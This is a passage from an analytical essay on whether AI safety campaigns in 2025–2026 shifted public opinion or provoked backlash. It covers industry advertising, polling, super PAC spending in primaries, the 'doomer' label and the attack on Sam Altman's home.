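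The formula doesn't include viewers' opinions before or after watching. Its inputs are also uncertain. One creator in the comparison objected that corrected data would raise the score for his short videos from 18 to 389, which Abramovitch and Chen's side disputed. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. That seems right, especially for stories about machines taking over, which people have long watched for fun. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month on this, a little of which could pay for surveys of viewers.

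### "Stop Hiring Humans"

Companies sometimes make the replacement claim themselves. Artisan, a Silicon Valley startup that sells AI "employees", put up billboards in San Francisco in late 2024 with the slogan "Stop hiring humans", and later advertised on the London Underground. One London poster showed an artificial woman beside a zero-star rating and the line "Ava took my job and did it better." Coffey writes in *Why the adverts trolling us about AI stealing our jobs* that she first suspected a joke or an activist's stunt.

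Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, called the campaign "rage-bait", but the reaction was stronger than he expected. Coffey reports hate mail and hundreds of death threats. Carmichael-Jack then said that the company didn't really want people to stop hiring humans and aimed to automate work people don't enjoy. The campaign reportedly brought in $2 million in new annual revenue within two months, so the offer must have appealed to some employers.

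The hostility shows that openly stating an intent to replace workers can make some people furious. It doesn't show how many people felt that way, because indifferent people had no reason to write in. It also doesn't show that anger at one company turns into support for a law. Coffey, a newspaper columnist, hoped the advertisements would "radicalise us" into demanding government action, but nobody surveyed the commuters to find out whether they did.

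Artisan's slogan gives campaigners better evidence of intent than a remark overheard at a conference, because the company paid to publish it. But Artisan is small and doesn't speak for Google or OpenAI, and the industry can point to Carmichael-Jack's retreat in reply. The slogan is also about jobs, so it doesn't support the claim that technologists want AI to replace humanity.

Leaders of much larger companies have said similar things without meaning to provoke. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, cites Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Angelo thinks such statements are partly responsible for public hostility to AI. If so, many Americans had heard from the industry that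 AI could replace them at work before any campaigner paid to repeat the message.

### Has opinion moved the wrong way?

Critics use the word "backlash" for opinion moving the wrong way, a loss of credibility, or an organized counter-attack. A campaign could suffer either of the last two while support for its policy rises.

National opinion has not obviously shifted in AI's favor. Angelo cites an NBC News poll from the spring of 2026 in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. But a message could have repelled the people it reached while other events turned the wider public against AI. In the AI Impacts polls, some people lowered their estimates of the risk after reading arguments about it, so warnings may not always help.

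Alex Bores's loss in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district can't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported it. Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Lasher co-sponsored the law and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future, a network of political groups that favors light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million in his favor.

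Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that the industry's attack had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. This is possible, but little-known candidates often gain support during a campaign, and Bores also had $15 million of help. To show that there was a backlash, Calvin would need to know how Bores would have done without the attacks. He lacks that comparison, as do the critics of AI safety campaigns.

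Other races were also inconclusive. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after criticizing political spending by AI groups and technology "oligarchs", but a challenger who attacked Representative Blake Moore over a data center lost. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates weren't definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

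### Losing credibility

A campaign can also lose credibility if people learn how it chose its message. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2026) says he disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects them. He objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He cites a British study, probably Social Change Lab's, in which warnings about extinction did badly and warnings about other harms did better, and he predicts a flood of messages about those other harms. When he judges an argument, he considers whether the people making it are consistent or just promoting whatever concern will sway the public at the moment.

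Protect What's Human is open to this charge because the Future of Life Institute is best known for warning about superhuman AI, while the campaign's advertisements are about work and children. The institute could reply that it worries about all of these things, and Aguirre's interview supports that. Choosing the most persuasive of several sincere concerns isn't dishonest. A campaigner who doesn't believe the replacement claim, or who quotes a technologist out of context, can't use that defense.

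Ng offers no evidence that ordinary voters have noticed the tactic or would mind it. A researcher could test this by showing two groups the same advertisement and telling only one of them that the sponsor's main worry is extinction. If support for regulation were lower in that group, opponents could easily weaken the campaign by publicizing the sponsor's main worry.

### The "doomer" charge

Opponents have already organized against the campaigners, mostly by attacking their motives. In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) describes his argument in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety groups, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors, including the Facebook co-founder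 Dustin Moskovitz. He also cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

It is fair to scrutinize the funding, but its source isn't evidence of its effect. Much of it paid for research and outreach to universities, governments and think tanks, not for advertising to the public. China and the United States also differ in far more ways than how much safety donors spend, so the effect of that money can't be isolated by comparing their polls.

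Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grantmaker, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and hopes to see its benefits realized. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, a movement many of the donors belong to, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the existential risks that the billionaires talk about. His answer was good in 2025 but is weaker now that a group known for warning about superhuman AI advertises about work and family life, because an opponent can say that AI safety donors are paying to encourage those everyday worries too.

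The Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have also called AI safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Anthropic answers that effective governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. These payments don't make the case for regulation wrong, but they are awkward for anyone who tells voters that "the AI companies" want to replace them, because one of those companies is funding allies of the campaign.

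The "doomer" label may not mean much to most voters. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal by a supporter with every reason to make the industry look foolish, mocks it for mailing leaflets about "doomers" to people who had never heard the word. The label may matter more to policymakers in Washington than to voters in Manhattan. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money on both sides has polarized the field, and that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or resist it, as the Trump administration does. A message could therefore win public support and still make a bill harder to pass.

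### The attack on Sam Altman's home

According to federal charges, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco on April 10, 2026, and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the suspect carried a document that described a plan to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to list other AI chief executives.

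Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the public conversation about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticized both people who promise a life of leisure and "doomers", who he said have a dark view of humanity. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, was blunter and told the doomers to look at "what they have helped incite". According to NonZero Newsletter, Weiss-Blatt read some of the suspect's online posts and concluded that existential-risk rhetoric had shaped "a long radicalization process".

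Advocates, including Aguirre in Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), condemned the attack. PauseAI is a protest group that wants to halt advanced AI development. According to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in about two years, one of which earned him a warning, but he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI calls attempts to blame the movement opportunistic and argues that peaceful groups give frightened people something constructive to do. Others noted that AI executives, including Altman, have also said that AI could cause mass destruction. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, also rejected the blame but said that preventing radicalization needs constant effort,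 because people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

The document is evidence of what the suspect believed. It can't show whether he would have been violent without the warnings, or which warning mattered, if any did. Millions of people have heard that AI could cause extinction and haven't attacked anyone, but ordinary experiments can't rule out a very rare effect. If a message drove one person in a million to violence, an experiment with 3,000 participants would have about a 0.3% chance of including such a person. PauseAI's claim that organized protest prevents violence is equally hard to test.

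Whatever caused this attack, a replacement message carries a risk that a general warning doesn't, because it gives frightened people someone to blame. Campaigners could reduce that risk by accusing companies instead of individuals and by giving listeners a law to demand. But people can become violent over AI without any talk of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data center. The council member found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers."

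Lehane later moved closer to the campaigners' position on regulation. On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills. He said a recent jump in AI's capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some bills it hadn't previously endorsed. If that is the true reason, the campaigns deserve little credit for the change, but OpenAI was still free to support regulation after the spring's accusations and the industry's political spending.

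### What moved opinion in 2026?

Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3. The same night, according to Stan, Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, lost despite $4.8 million in support from two groups linked to Leading the Future. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". The year's swing against Republicans is a simpler explanation for her loss than attacks tying her to the AI industry, because most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those the pro-regulation side supported.

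The data-center votes don't measure opposition to replacement either, because residents also had local reasons to object, such as power bills and noise. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who thinks AI companies underestimated public anger at data centers and at unavoidable systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". He may well be right about all of it, but an election result can't separate those grievances.

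Besides the advertising, several events gave people new reasons to worry. The Hugging Face incident in July made catastrophic risk more believable to Engagious' test audiences. In September and October, staff who had resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticized the companies. Anyone who became more worried in the autumn could have been reacting to these events, to the election campaign, or to AI at work. Majorities already wanted regulation in 2025, so neither the later events nor the Future of Life Institute's advertisements can explain all of the support.

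Suppose support for regulation had risen from 75% to 80% during the year in the institute's five states, and from 75% to 79% elsewhere. National events would presumably have affected both groups, so only the extra point could be attributed to the campaign. With 1,000 people in each of the four polls, the margin of error on that difference would be about five points. The comparison would also be unreliable because the institute chose the states itself, and several were already debating AI laws. In its next campaign, the institute could avoid that problem by choosing at random which television markets receive its advertisements.
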